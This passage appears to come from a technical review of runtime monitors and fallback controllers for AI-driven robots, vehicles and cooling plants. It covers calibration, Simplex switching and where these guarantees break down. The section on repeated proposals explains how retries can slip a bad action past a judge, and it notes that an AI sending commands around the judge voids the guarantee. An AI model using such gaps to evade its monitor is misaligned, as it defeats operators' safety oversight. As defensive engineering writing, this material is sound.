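where n is the number of runs, α is the limit, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest number. During operation, the judge raises an alarm as soon as a score exceeds it.

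This works because a new successful run under the same conditions is no different from the other 99, so its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if that score is above the threshold, in places 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5 in 100. This result doesn't depend on how the judge works or how its scores are distributed.

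The formula also determines how many runs a limit requires. With 18 runs and a 5% limit, k is 19. The list has no 19th number, so the threshold becomes infinite and the judge never raises an alarm. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful runs on a physical arm for calibration, so they could not set a limit below about 7%.

Each run contributes only one number because its steps are not independent. A high score at one step is usually followed by a high score at the next, so 99 runs of 200 steps are not 19,800 separate examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* calibrates on whole runs for this reason. The resulting limit covers a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, provided the run is no longer than the calibration runs.

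The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded. A particular set can give a threshold that is too low. The binomial distribution gives a true false-alarm rate above 5% for about 45% of sets and above 9% for about 5% of sets. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) computes the threshold 32 times, each time from a random half of the available runs, and averages the results, which makes the threshold less dependent on the choice of calibration runs.

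The limit also holds only on average across tasks. If a robot does ten tasks equally often and every false alarm occurs in the same one, half of that task's successful runs could have false alarms while the robot as a whole stays within 5%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each task, but the engineer then needs enough successful runs of every task.

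### What the limit does not guarantee

Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the judge catches failures, because the procedure uses only successful runs. A judge that produced random numbers would still meet the 5% limit, but it would catch only about 5% of failures if failed runs were as long as successful ones.

The limit may not hold under distribution shift either. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG on familiar tasks, then tested it on familiar and new ones. The table shows averages over 14 experiments that divided the tasks in different ways. A failure counts as caught if the alarm came by the time the failure began.

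| Chosen limit | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| 30% | 29% | 83% | 57% | 77% |
| 50% | 46% | 92% | 79% | 90% |

On familiar tasks, the average false-alarm rate stayed just under each limit, although only 57% to 71% of individual experiments met it. On new tasks, the judge raised up to twice as many false alarms as the limit allowed and still caught fewer failures. *SAFE* had the same problem with new tasks, where its false alarms stayed close to the limit on two benchmarks but exceeded it on three.

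New tasks are only one source of shift. *Foundational World Models* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, and changes in the surroundings or operator behavior. Any of these can make old calibration runs unrepresentative, so a machine that has been in service for a long time may need new runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether training and calibrating a judge on deliberately altered runs can make it less sensitive to such changes.

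Finally, every false alarm counts the same toward the limit, whether it turns on a light or stops an arm holding a pan of hot oil. If the judge overrides the controller and the run continues, the machine may reach states that never occurred in the calibration runs, and the limit no longer applies to the rest of that run.

Podolinsky and colleagues address the first of these gaps by using Learn-then-Test to limit missed failures as well. The method needs failed runs with the start of each failure marked. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, it counts the successful runs with an alarm and the failed runs without a timely one. It accepts a threshold only if both counts are too low to be likely by chance. With at least 90% probability, all accepted thresholds meet the targets for false alarms and missed failures on new runs from the same conditions. If no threshold passes, the engineer learns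 before deployment that the judge cannot meet the targets.

With a 10% limit on false alarms, Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold in most of the 14 experiments, even for detecting just 10% of failures, the weakest target tried. With a 20% limit and a detection target of only 35%, it found a threshold in seven experiments. All seven thresholds met both requirements on familiar tasks. On new tasks, five of the seven kept false alarms within the limit, compared with three of 14 for ordinary conformal calibration.

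Part of this advantage comes from conservative thresholds. On familiar tasks, the seven thresholds produced false alarms in about 10% of successful runs, half the limit, so the rate could rise without exceeding it. They also caught fewer failures on those tasks, 58% compared with 73%. The comparison leaves out the seven experiments in which the method found no threshold, and those may have been harder.

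### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold works badly for scores that accumulate, such as *SAFE*'s running total. A score of 8 is alarming after 10 steps but may be normal after 200. The threshold has to be set above the high scores at the end of successful runs, so a failure near the start may take a long time to detect.

The threshold can instead follow the usual course of a successful run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) averages the scores of successful calibration runs at each moment to get a typical curve. It then finds each run's largest deviation from this curve, and sets the threshold above the curve by a margin that covers all but a fraction α of the runs. *SAFE* uses a similar method, but its margin can also vary over time. Because each run still contributes only its largest deviation, the limit can cover the whole run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* treats its limit as approximate,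 however, because it omits the small correction from the "+ 1" in the formula for k.

A constant threshold can work better than a changing one. Podolinsky and colleagues tried both kinds on VLA-TuG's scores with a 20% limit. On familiar tasks, the constant threshold caught 73% of failures in time and the changing one caught 54%, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. VLA-TuG's score always stays between 0 and 1, so a changing threshold is less necessary for it than for a score that keeps growing.

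*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates every time step separately in one version of FIPER. This makes the judge more sensitive but raises more false alarms, because every step adds another chance that a successful run will cross the threshold. FIPER compensates by requiring both of its signals, novelty and uncertainty, to cross their thresholds. The combination cannot raise more false alarms than either signal alone, and it still flagged 91% of failures. In a judge like ReAP, either part can raise the alarm, so two parts that are each limited to false alarms in 5% of successful runs could together produce them in up to 10%.

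### Waiting for sustained evidence

A shadow or a brief slip of the gripper can make a score jump for a moment, so many systems act only if the evidence persists. The catheter robot, for example, withdrew its wire only after six high scores in a row. MIND, by Ahmed and colleagues, instead averages each named feature over a short, a middle and a long window before computing its score, so a briefly active feature has little influence.

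In the catheter simulations, waiting six steps used up about 0.8 seconds of the roughly 3 seconds of warning. That delay may be too long for a fast-moving machine.

The engineer can calibrate such a rule in the same way as a single threshold. For each successful run, they take the lowest score in every group of six consecutive steps and record the highest of these values. The rule raises an alarm exactly when this number exceeds the threshold, so the ranking argument still works. But the calibration runs must be new to the judge, because a judge usually scores runs from its training more favourably than new ones. Ahmed and colleagues set MIND's threshold so that a small, fixed share of the successful runs used to fit the judge would trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm rate in use may be higher than intended.

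### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

A cooling plant may run for months without a natural end, so an engineer cannot collect 99 complete runs of it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such systems that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

The monitor checks a certificate, which is a formula that supports a claim about the machine's behaviour, such as that it will stay safe or reach its target. The formula assigns a number to each state of the machine, and the claim holds if this number is expected to fall, or at least not rise, from one step to the next. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a supermartingale. Engineers establish the property using a model of the machine, or train a neural network to satisfy it, but the real machine may behave differently.

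A single rise doesn't show that the certificate has failed, because the condition concerns only the average. So the monitor places imaginary bets that the number will rise by more than the certificate allows. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it at each step. As long as the certificate holds, the odds never favour the monitor, and by Ville's inequality the probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor therefore raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

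Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of a robot climbing a hill. Each step moves it forward or makes it slip back by the same distance, and the certificate allows it to slip a quarter of the time. A slip scores +3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the permitted rate of slipping, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Three forward steps more than cancel one slip, but ten slips in a row bring the wealth to about 24 and trigger the alarm. If the robot starts slipping half the time, the alarm typically comes after roughly 32 steps. The actual monitor varies its stake based on earlier results, and the 5% limit holds as long as each stake is set before the step's result is known.

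Such a monitor can take a long time to detect a small fault. Giacobbe and colleagues increased the heat loss in simulations of a heated building. The best version of their monitor detected the change in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations when the loss rose by 8% and 732 when it rose by 12%. The other two versions did not detect it in any run. When the researchers weakened another system's controller by 5%, every version failed to detect the change in more than half of the runs, even though the certificate was wrong at every step.

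In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same betting principle on a robot arm controlled by π0.5. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing on its hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a permitted area. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 faulty runs (46.11%) were unsafe. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes, 19 (10.56%) were unsafe. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left the area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

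These results depend on a threshold that starts low and rises during the run. Cao and colleagues set a nominal limit of 10%, for which the usual threshold is a wealth of 10. They started the threshold at about 3.7 instead, which weakens the guaranteed limit to about 27%. With the usual threshold, 22.22% of the faulty runs were unsafe. They saw no alarms in runs without a fault. Without the stop, only 6.67% of the faulty runs completed the task, so the test shows little about how often stopping would spoil a run that was going well.

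A false alarm here means an alarm raised while the certificate still holds, not an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. The two can differ because a robot can leave its permitted area while the certificate holds, or stay inside the area after the certificate has become wrong. In Cao and colleagues' version, the limit on the probability of a false alarm applies to each run separately. To keep the probability of *any* false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, an engineer could give each run a limit of 0.05%, but the wealth would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20 before an alarm is raised.

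### When failures are rare

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how often the robot fails, as well as on the limit set on false alarms. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 20 of them fail. A judge that detects 95% of failures catches 19. If it also raises false alarms in 5% of the 980 successful runs, that adds 49 false alarms, so only 19 of the 68 alarms (28%) are real.

In general, if a fraction π of runs fail, the probability that an alarm is real is

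π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. In this example, perfect detection would add only one real alarm. To make half of the alarms real, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.9%.

Laboratory tests can hide this problem because researchers often choose conditions in which the robot fails often. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulations, 58% of runs failed. From their targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% detection, they calculate that at least 71% of alarms are real. If only 2% of runs failed, the same targets would guarantee just 3.4%. The failure rate can also change after deployment, so they suggest updating the estimate of π as new runs come in.

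Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much harm a failure does. A person who has to respond to each one may also stop taking the alarms seriously.

### When the AI can propose again

Some controllers can generate several candidate actions and submit another when the judge rejects the first. This gives the judge more chances to accept a bad action.

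Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out how quickly the risk grows. They consider a situation in which every available action is bad, meaning that it could break a safety rule or leave the fallback controller unable to prevent that. The judge tests each proposal separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. If the errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one bad action in k tries is

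1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

This probability is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The controller only has to keep proposing different actions, and need not be trying to deceive the judge.

Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the judge errs on either all of the proposals or none of them, the risk stays at 5% however many tries are allowed. In the worst case, where no two errors can occur together, the risk rises to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure therefore cannot tell how safe the system is when retries are allowed.

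Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. At each decision, the judge determines which actions it will accept, regardless of what the AI proposes. The machine carries out a proposed action only if it is in this set, and otherwise switches to the fallback controller. A bad action can get through only if the set contains one, so the risk at that decision is no greater than the probability that it does, however many actions the AI tries. Wan and colleagues also prove that no smaller upper limit holds for every possible controller, since some controller could find the bad action in the set and propose it.

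To build the set, the judge estimates a range of states that the machine might be in and accepts only the actions that are safe in all of them. The warehouse robot, for example, needs 0.95 metres of clearance at 1.2 metres per second. If its sensors indicate a clearance between 0.8 and 1.1 metres, the judge has to assume 0.8 and use the stopping-distance formula to limit the speed to about 1.04 metres per second. It will refuse 1.2 metres per second however many times the AI proposes it. The remaining risk is that the true clearance is below 0.8 metres, or that the formula or the fallback controller is wrong.

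The estimated ranges have to be right for all the relevant quantities at once. If the judge estimates 13 independent quantities and each range has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 13 are right is only 51%. The guarantee also fails if the AI can send commands to the motors without going through the judge, or if the judge relaxes its test whenever the AI reports high confidence.

One benefit is that engineers can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the safety argument, as long as the estimate of the machine's state does not depend on which controller is running. A conformal threshold does not allow this, because it is calculated from one controller's runs.

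The main difficulty is that someone must know which actions are safe in each state. Wan and colleagues assume this is known. A formula gives safe speeds for the warehouse robot, but nobody has a comparable formula for pouring coffee beans without spilling them, which is the kind of task that needs a learned judge.

### When two situations look the same

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every judge, however well trained. Suppose a robot arm is about to move an opaque cup, and its camera cannot show whether the cup is empty or full of hot coffee. A fast movement is safe if the cup is empty and dangerous if it is full. Let α be the probability that the judge accepts a dangerous action when the cup is full, and β the probability that it refuses the fast movement when the cup is empty. Let δ measure how well the available evidence distinguishes the two situations, from 0 if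 it is no help at all to 1 if it always separates them. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The inequality holds because the judge's decision can depend only on its evidence. If the evidence is the same whether the cup is empty or full, the judge must accept the fast movement equally often in both cases. More generally, the two acceptance rates can differ by at most δ. The judge accepts the movement with probability 1 − β when the cup is empty and at most α when it is full. So 1 − β cannot exceed α + δ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

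With only the camera, δ is 0, so a judge that accepts a dangerous action at most 5% of the time must refuse the fast movement at least 95% of the time when the cup is empty. If a rough weight sensor raised δ to 0.5, the minimum refusal rate would fall to 45%. More training or longer observation with the same camera would not help, because the missing information is not in the images.

The robot can operate safely without resolving the ambiguity. Its operators can make sure only empty cups reach it, or the judge can accept only a slow movement that is safe in both cases. If no proposed action is safe in both, the judge has to reject them all and hand control to the fallback controller.

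## What can the machine do after a verdict of "invalid"?

Engineers can attach several automatic responses to an "invalid" verdict. These differ in how much control they take away from the AI, and switching to a fallback controller is one of the stronger ones.

The mildest response is to discard the command and use another. This suits a controller that proposes many candidates, but Wan and colleagues showed that each extra candidate can increase the chance that the judge accepts a bad command.

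A safety filter instead changes the command as little as needed. If the warehouse robot's AI proposes 1.2 metres per second and the clearance supports only 1.04, the filter lowers the speed to 1.04 and leaves the direction alone. In general, it picks the command u that minimises

‖u − u_AI‖²

among all commands that keep the machine in a safe set of states, where u_AI is the AI's proposal. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a filter has to solve such a problem while the machine runs and that it introduces chattering, which means rapid back-and-forth changes in the command. A filter also needs a mathematical description of the safe set. A learned judge that gives a command a risk score of 0.9 does not by itself reveal which nearby command would be better.

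Stronger responses change what the machine is doing. The machine can slow down, hold its position, or retreat, as the catheter robot did when it withdrew its wire. It can also switch to a fallback controller that drives, flies or steers on its own, or cut the power.

A stronger response is not always safer. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automatic insulin pump. The pump's most drastic response is to switch off, but that does not remove the insulin it has already delivered. If the last dose was too large, the patient's blood sugar will still fall too low, so the system has to refuse such a dose before the pump delivers it.

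### How far a robot travels before it stops

Even a simple emergency stop takes time. Suppose a mobile robot moves at 1.5 metres per second. Its judge produces ten scores per second and stops the robot after five high scores in a row. If trouble starts just after a score, 0.1 seconds pass before the first high score and another 0.4 before the fifth. Add 0.05 seconds to compute and send the verdict and 0.1 for the brakes to engage, and the total delay is 0.65 seconds. If the robot then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the formula for the warehouse robot's stopping distance, without the safety margin, gives

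1.5 × 0.65 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.975 + 0.5625 ≈ 1.54 metres.

If an obstacle was 1.2 metres away when the trouble started, the robot hits it at almost 1.2 metres per second, even though the verdict was correct.

| Change to the robot | Distance travelled |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 m |
| Brakes twice as strong | 1.26 m |
| Stops after one high score instead of five | 0.94 m |
| Moves at half the speed | 0.63 m |

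In this example, the robot covers more ground before it starts to brake than while braking, so a faster verdict helps more than stronger brakes. A judge can reach a verdict faster by acting on a single high score, but it will then raise more false alarms. One possible compromise is for the robot to slow down at the first high score and stop only if the scores stay high.

### The Simplex architecture

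The Simplex architecture makes sure that a response starts early enough to work. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating controllers while a machine was running. It has three parts:

- an unproven controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, which in this case is the AI
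- a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified
- a decision module that chooses which of the two controls the machine

The fallback controller can guarantee safety only from certain states, which Phan and colleagues call its *recoverable region*. This region is the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback controller is in charge. For example, a car heading for a wall one metre away at motorway speed is outside the region, because its brakes cannot prevent the collision.

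The decision module predicts the state the machine would reach in the next time step if it followed the AI's proposed command. If that state is outside R, the module rejects the command and switches to the fallback controller. The machine is still inside R at that moment, so the fallback controller can succeed.

Phan and colleagues work this out for a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. Its fallback controller begins by braking as hard as it can. At speed v, with maximum braking a, the rover is in a recoverable state if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least

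0.20 + v²/(2a) + 0.01 metres.

The 0.20 is a safety margin, and the 0.01 covers obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs 0.41 metres to stop, including both allowances. It can travel another 0.08 metres during a 0.1-second time step. So the decision module switches if the AI proposes to continue at top speed towards an obstacle less than 0.49 metres away.

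This rule does not require a prediction of whether the AI will fail. The decision module lets the AI take a poor route or miss its target as long as the fallback controller could still prevent a collision. A learned judge can detect such failures and respond earlier, but its verdict does not guarantee that the fallback controller will work. An engineer can combine the two by letting the judge trigger an early switch to the fallback controller and using the Simplex rule to set the latest moment at which the switch can happen.

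The guarantee assumes that the decision module correctly identifies the machine's current state and predicts the next one, and that the engineers have worked out the recoverable region. If they can prove that only a small part of this region is safe, the module will take control from the AI more often than necessary. Jäger and colleagues try to reduce this problem for mobile robots by using several fallback controllers and computing their safe regions for the current conditions. The robot can then switch between these controllers as it recovers, which lets the AI operate in a wider range of states.

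*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the protective layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. Such models are very hard to verify directly. With Simplex, engineers can focus on verifying the much simpler fallback controller and the switching rule.

### Giving control back to the AI

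In the original Simplex design, the AI remained disabled after a switch to the fallback controller until someone re-enabled it. This is safe, but the fallback controller may be slow or unable to finish the task. If the AI regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may repeat the command that triggered the switch, and control then passes back and forth.

Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the AI in their version, Neural Simplex. One simulates the AI's next few steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger another switch. The other requires the machine to be well away from the switching boundary. The rover uses the second kind of rule and returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. That distance leaves room for five steps at top speed plus the 0.41 metres the rover needs to stop safely.

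Neural Simplex also retrains the AI while the fallback controller is in charge. The AI keeps proposing commands, which the rover does not carry out. A simulation predicts the result of each one, and the training penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The decision module switched to the fallback controller in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. In tests of the AI without any protection, run from 1,000 starting positions, retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

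An AI that trains with an override may never learn to avoid its own mistakes unless it is also penalized for them. Phan and colleagues showed this with a controller that balances a pendulum. In one version of the training, they replaced every unrecoverable command with the fallback controller's command, and the AI learned only from the replacement. When they tested this AI without the fallback, it proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. An AI trained with penalties for its unrecoverable commands proposed none.

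Retraining the AI does not affect the Simplex guarantee, which holds for any command the AI might propose. But if the judge is learned, engineers may have to retrain or recalibrate it too.

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different methods for switching to the fallback controller and for switching back. The switch to the fallback has to be fast, so a small neural network compares the expected speed and collision risk of the two controllers in the current conditions. The return can wait because the fallback controller is already in charge, so a planner first simulates possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults. It returns control only if the expected benefit is large enough after subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of earlier switches. The penalty does not apply to switches to the fallback controller, since it could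 delay an emergency response.

The AI may be driving faster than the fallback controller can handle, so the car slows down as part of the handover. Dynamic Simplex also does not allow control to return to the AI at intersections, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. They compared it with a system that never returned control and with one that returned control based only on current conditions. The table shows median travel times.

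| Track | No return to the AI | Return based on current conditions | Dynamic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s |
| 2 | No run finished | 108 s | 111 s |
| 3 | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s |
| 4 | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s |

On Track 2, the fallback controller could not finish the route even when it drove the whole way, so switching to it permanently could not succeed either. It was the simulator's ordinary autopilot, and nobody had verified it, although a Simplex fallback should be verified.

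Planning ahead made little difference to reliability when all the sensors worked. The system that considered only current conditions failed to finish 3 of its 120 runs, and Dynamic Simplex failed to finish 1. When the researchers permanently blocked the centre camera partway through the runs, the failures rose to 33 and 6 respectively. A car with a blocked camera may be safe for the moment on an easy stretch of road, but the AI won't see properly at the next junction.

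Neither a delay nor a penalty guarantees that the machine will eventually finish its task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) provides such a guarantee under certain conditions. Its system gives each state a number that reaches zero at the goal. A bad command by the AI can raise the number by up to Δ before the fallback controller takes over. The fallback controller must then lower the number by at least δ, which must be larger than Δ, before it returns control. Each full cycle therefore lowers the number by at least δ − Δ. If the number can never exceed 100, Δ is 3 and δ is 5, the fallback controller can take over at most 51 times before the machine reaches its goal.

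Heydari Shahna and colleagues ran the system on a 6,000-kilogram robot in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. The fallback controller took over eight times and returned control each time. In 20 simulated runs, the robot reached its goal every time with the rule and 18 times without it. However, the AI alone and the fallback controller alone each reached the goal in all 20 runs too, so these simulations do not show that switching was useful. The researchers have not verified that the physical robot meets the conditions of their proof.

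### When stopping is unsafe

Engineers often choose stopping as the fallback because it is simple, and it usually works for a wheeled robot on level ground. But a walking robot can fall over if its legs freeze mid-step, and an aeroplane in flight cannot stop. A robot arm can stop, but if its gripper opens, it drops whatever it was holding.

A drone can respond to a verdict of "invalid" by landing, but some places are unsafe to land. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) consider a delivery drone that navigates with a learned vision system. If the vision system fails above a busy road, landing there is dangerous, and the drone can no longer see a safer spot. They propose keeping a workable fallback plan ready at all times, so that the drone already has one when an alarm occurs.

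The method first identifies *recovery sets*, which are sets of states in which the machine can remain safe indefinitely without its vision system. For the drone, this could mean standing on the ground away from the road. At each time step, a planner computes two plans. The main plan pursues the task using the vision system. The fallback plan must reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only sensors that keep working when vision fails, despite wind and the normal errors in the drone's estimated position.

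The main plan and the fallback plan must start with the same command. The drone carries out this command and then computes two new plans. If the judge raises an alarm at that point, the drone has already taken the first step of the previous fallback plan and can continue with the second step. If no suitable pair of plans exists, the drone has to change its main plan, for example by slowing down or taking another route.

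In a simulation of the road, the drone slowed down as it approached and crossed only after finding a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback plan only after its vision failed had to crash-land on the road. In another simulation, the drone was about to land when its vision failed, and the safe response was to fly away. These simulations used a perfect judge, so they tested only the planning.

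Sinha and colleagues tested the method with a learned judge on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and direction from camera images. It had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test runs also included rain, snow and darkness. The judge was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs an image, and its score was the reconstruction error. After an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop.

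The researchers calibrated this judge to limit missed failures, whereas the usual conformal method limits false alarms. They recorded 100 runs in which they knew the true position, and noted the judge's score when the network's error first became too large. They set the threshold low enough that most of these scores would have triggered an alarm. To miss at most 5% of errors, an engineer needs at least 20 runs in which the network went wrong.

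With a limit of 10%, the aircraft did not leave the runway in any of the 900 test runs. Over 80% of its stops prevented it from doing so. The remaining stops were unnecessary in hindsight, partly because a large error in the estimated position does not always lead to an accident. The method cannot return control after an alarm, so each of these stops ended the run.

### Teaching a robot to stop and keep hold

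A vision-language-action model has no simple formula for its recoverable region, and the right way to stop depends on what the robot is holding. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tried to train a safe response into the model itself, so that a robot would refuse one forbidden task but keep its other skills.

They found that a model that has learned not to start a task may still finish it. They let the original controller begin a task in simulation, then switched to a model trained to refuse it. Some models that never turned on a stove from the usual starting position did so in nearly every run when they took over early in the task, and in every run when they took over halfway. These models had learned to stop at the beginning, so they had never learned what to do from later positions. Other models left the task unfinished but dropped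 the bottle the robot was holding.

A method called SAFI uses demonstrations of the forbidden task. It replaces the movements at every moment of a demonstration with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is, so the model learns to hold still in the middle of the task as well as at the start. At the same time, the model trains on the original movements for all permitted tasks.

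Liu, Wang and colleagues tested SAFI on a version of OpenVLA. The new model took over shortly after the gripper closed in half of the tests, and midway between that point and the end of the task in the other half. The table shows averages over three groups of tasks. "Physical incidents" are events such as dropping an object or knocking one over.

| Model that takes over | Finished the forbidden task | Physical incidents |
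|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained to avoid the demonstrated movements | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Trained to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% |

Training a model only to avoid certain movements prevented most of the forbidden tasks, but the model caused more incidents than the original controller. It had not learned what to do instead, and in every run it issued commands at the limits of what the arm could do. With SAFI, held objects ended up on average 3.1 centimetres from where they were at the takeover.

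Without the training on permitted tasks, the model froze on those too and completed none of them. The training raised its success rate on them to 97% in one group and 93% in another, close to the original controller's 99% and 94%.

These results do not show that a learned response is better than a fixed one. Before including each task, Liu, Wang and colleagues checked that a script telling the arm to hold still would prevent both the forbidden outcome and any incident. A judge could therefore have triggered that script and achieved the same result without retraining the model. A learned response would be more valuable where holding still is wrong, for example when an object is about to tip over or the robot is pressing against something. They leave those cases to future work. They tested only in simulation, and no judge decided when to switch.

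### Data-centre cooling

A cooling plant changes much more slowly than a robot arm, so there is time to check a command several times. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier system from 2016 only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. The operators said this took too much effort and asked whether the AI could do it automatically.

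Every five minutes, the new system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system estimates its confidence in each action and discards the low-confidence ones. It then checks the best action against the operators' list of limits. The data centre's own control system checks the action again, using a separate set of limits, before carrying it out.

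If the plant violates a limit anyway, the system automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules then take over. Google also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range at first, giving up some energy savings for safety. Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better at launch than before it, and about 30% better nine months later.

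Google, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane later applied a similar system to two other sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the checks in more detail. At each step, the system generates about 100,000 possible actions that respect the fixed limits on equipment settings. A group of neural networks predicts what each action would do to measurements such as water temperature. The system discards an action if

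μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is how much they disagree, α sets the level of caution and u is the limit. For example, if water must stay below 12°C and the networks predict 11.5°C on average with a disagreement of 0.4°C, the action passes when α is 1 but fails when α is 2. Of the remaining actions, the system usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, and sometimes tries a less certain one in order to learn. The building's own control system then checks the action and can still modify it.

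Over three months, the AI and Trane's conventional controller took turns running each plant, usually for a day at a time. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Both controllers sometimes violated the temperature and flow limits, at similar rates, partly because some limits were too tight to meet.

The 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the measurements also interacted unexpectedly, and some combinations left no permitted action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system then returns control to the building's conventional controller. That controller is a good fallback because it ran the plant before the AI was installed.

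Researchers have since tried other ways to keep cooling systems within their limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a system that corrects actions after the AI chooses them. The corrections led to far fewer temperature violations than only penalising violations during training, and the system still saved substantial energy. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing each action on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, before carrying it out.

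Reported savings vary widely. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* cites a data centre in the tropics that saved 3% at full load and 5.5% at part load, while *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% at another site. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may not predict another operator's savings.

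All of these checks depend on accurate predictions of what an action will do. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found that their networks often made predictions from the current state of the plant alone, without using the proposed action. The conventional controller had kept many settings the same in the historical data, so the networks could predict well without learning what those settings did. The engineers found the problem, which ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed, by changing one setting at a time (for example, raising a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit) and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what cooling experts expected. They then redesigned the networks and trained them mainly on data from periods when the AI was in control, because the AI had used a much wider range of settings.

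## Can a person act on a warning in time?

The operators of a cooling plant may have several minutes to look at a doubtful command, while a driver or a surgeon may have a few seconds. In that time the person has to notice the warning, understand what is wrong, decide how to respond, and act.

An observer can easily mistake one of these steps for another. In an example from Feng (2026), *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may only have done as asked. The reply may express confidence in the car rather than readiness to steer it. Feng argues that looking, understanding, intending to act and being able to control the car develop at different rates, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

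### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements come from research on conditional automation, in which the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal past 10%.

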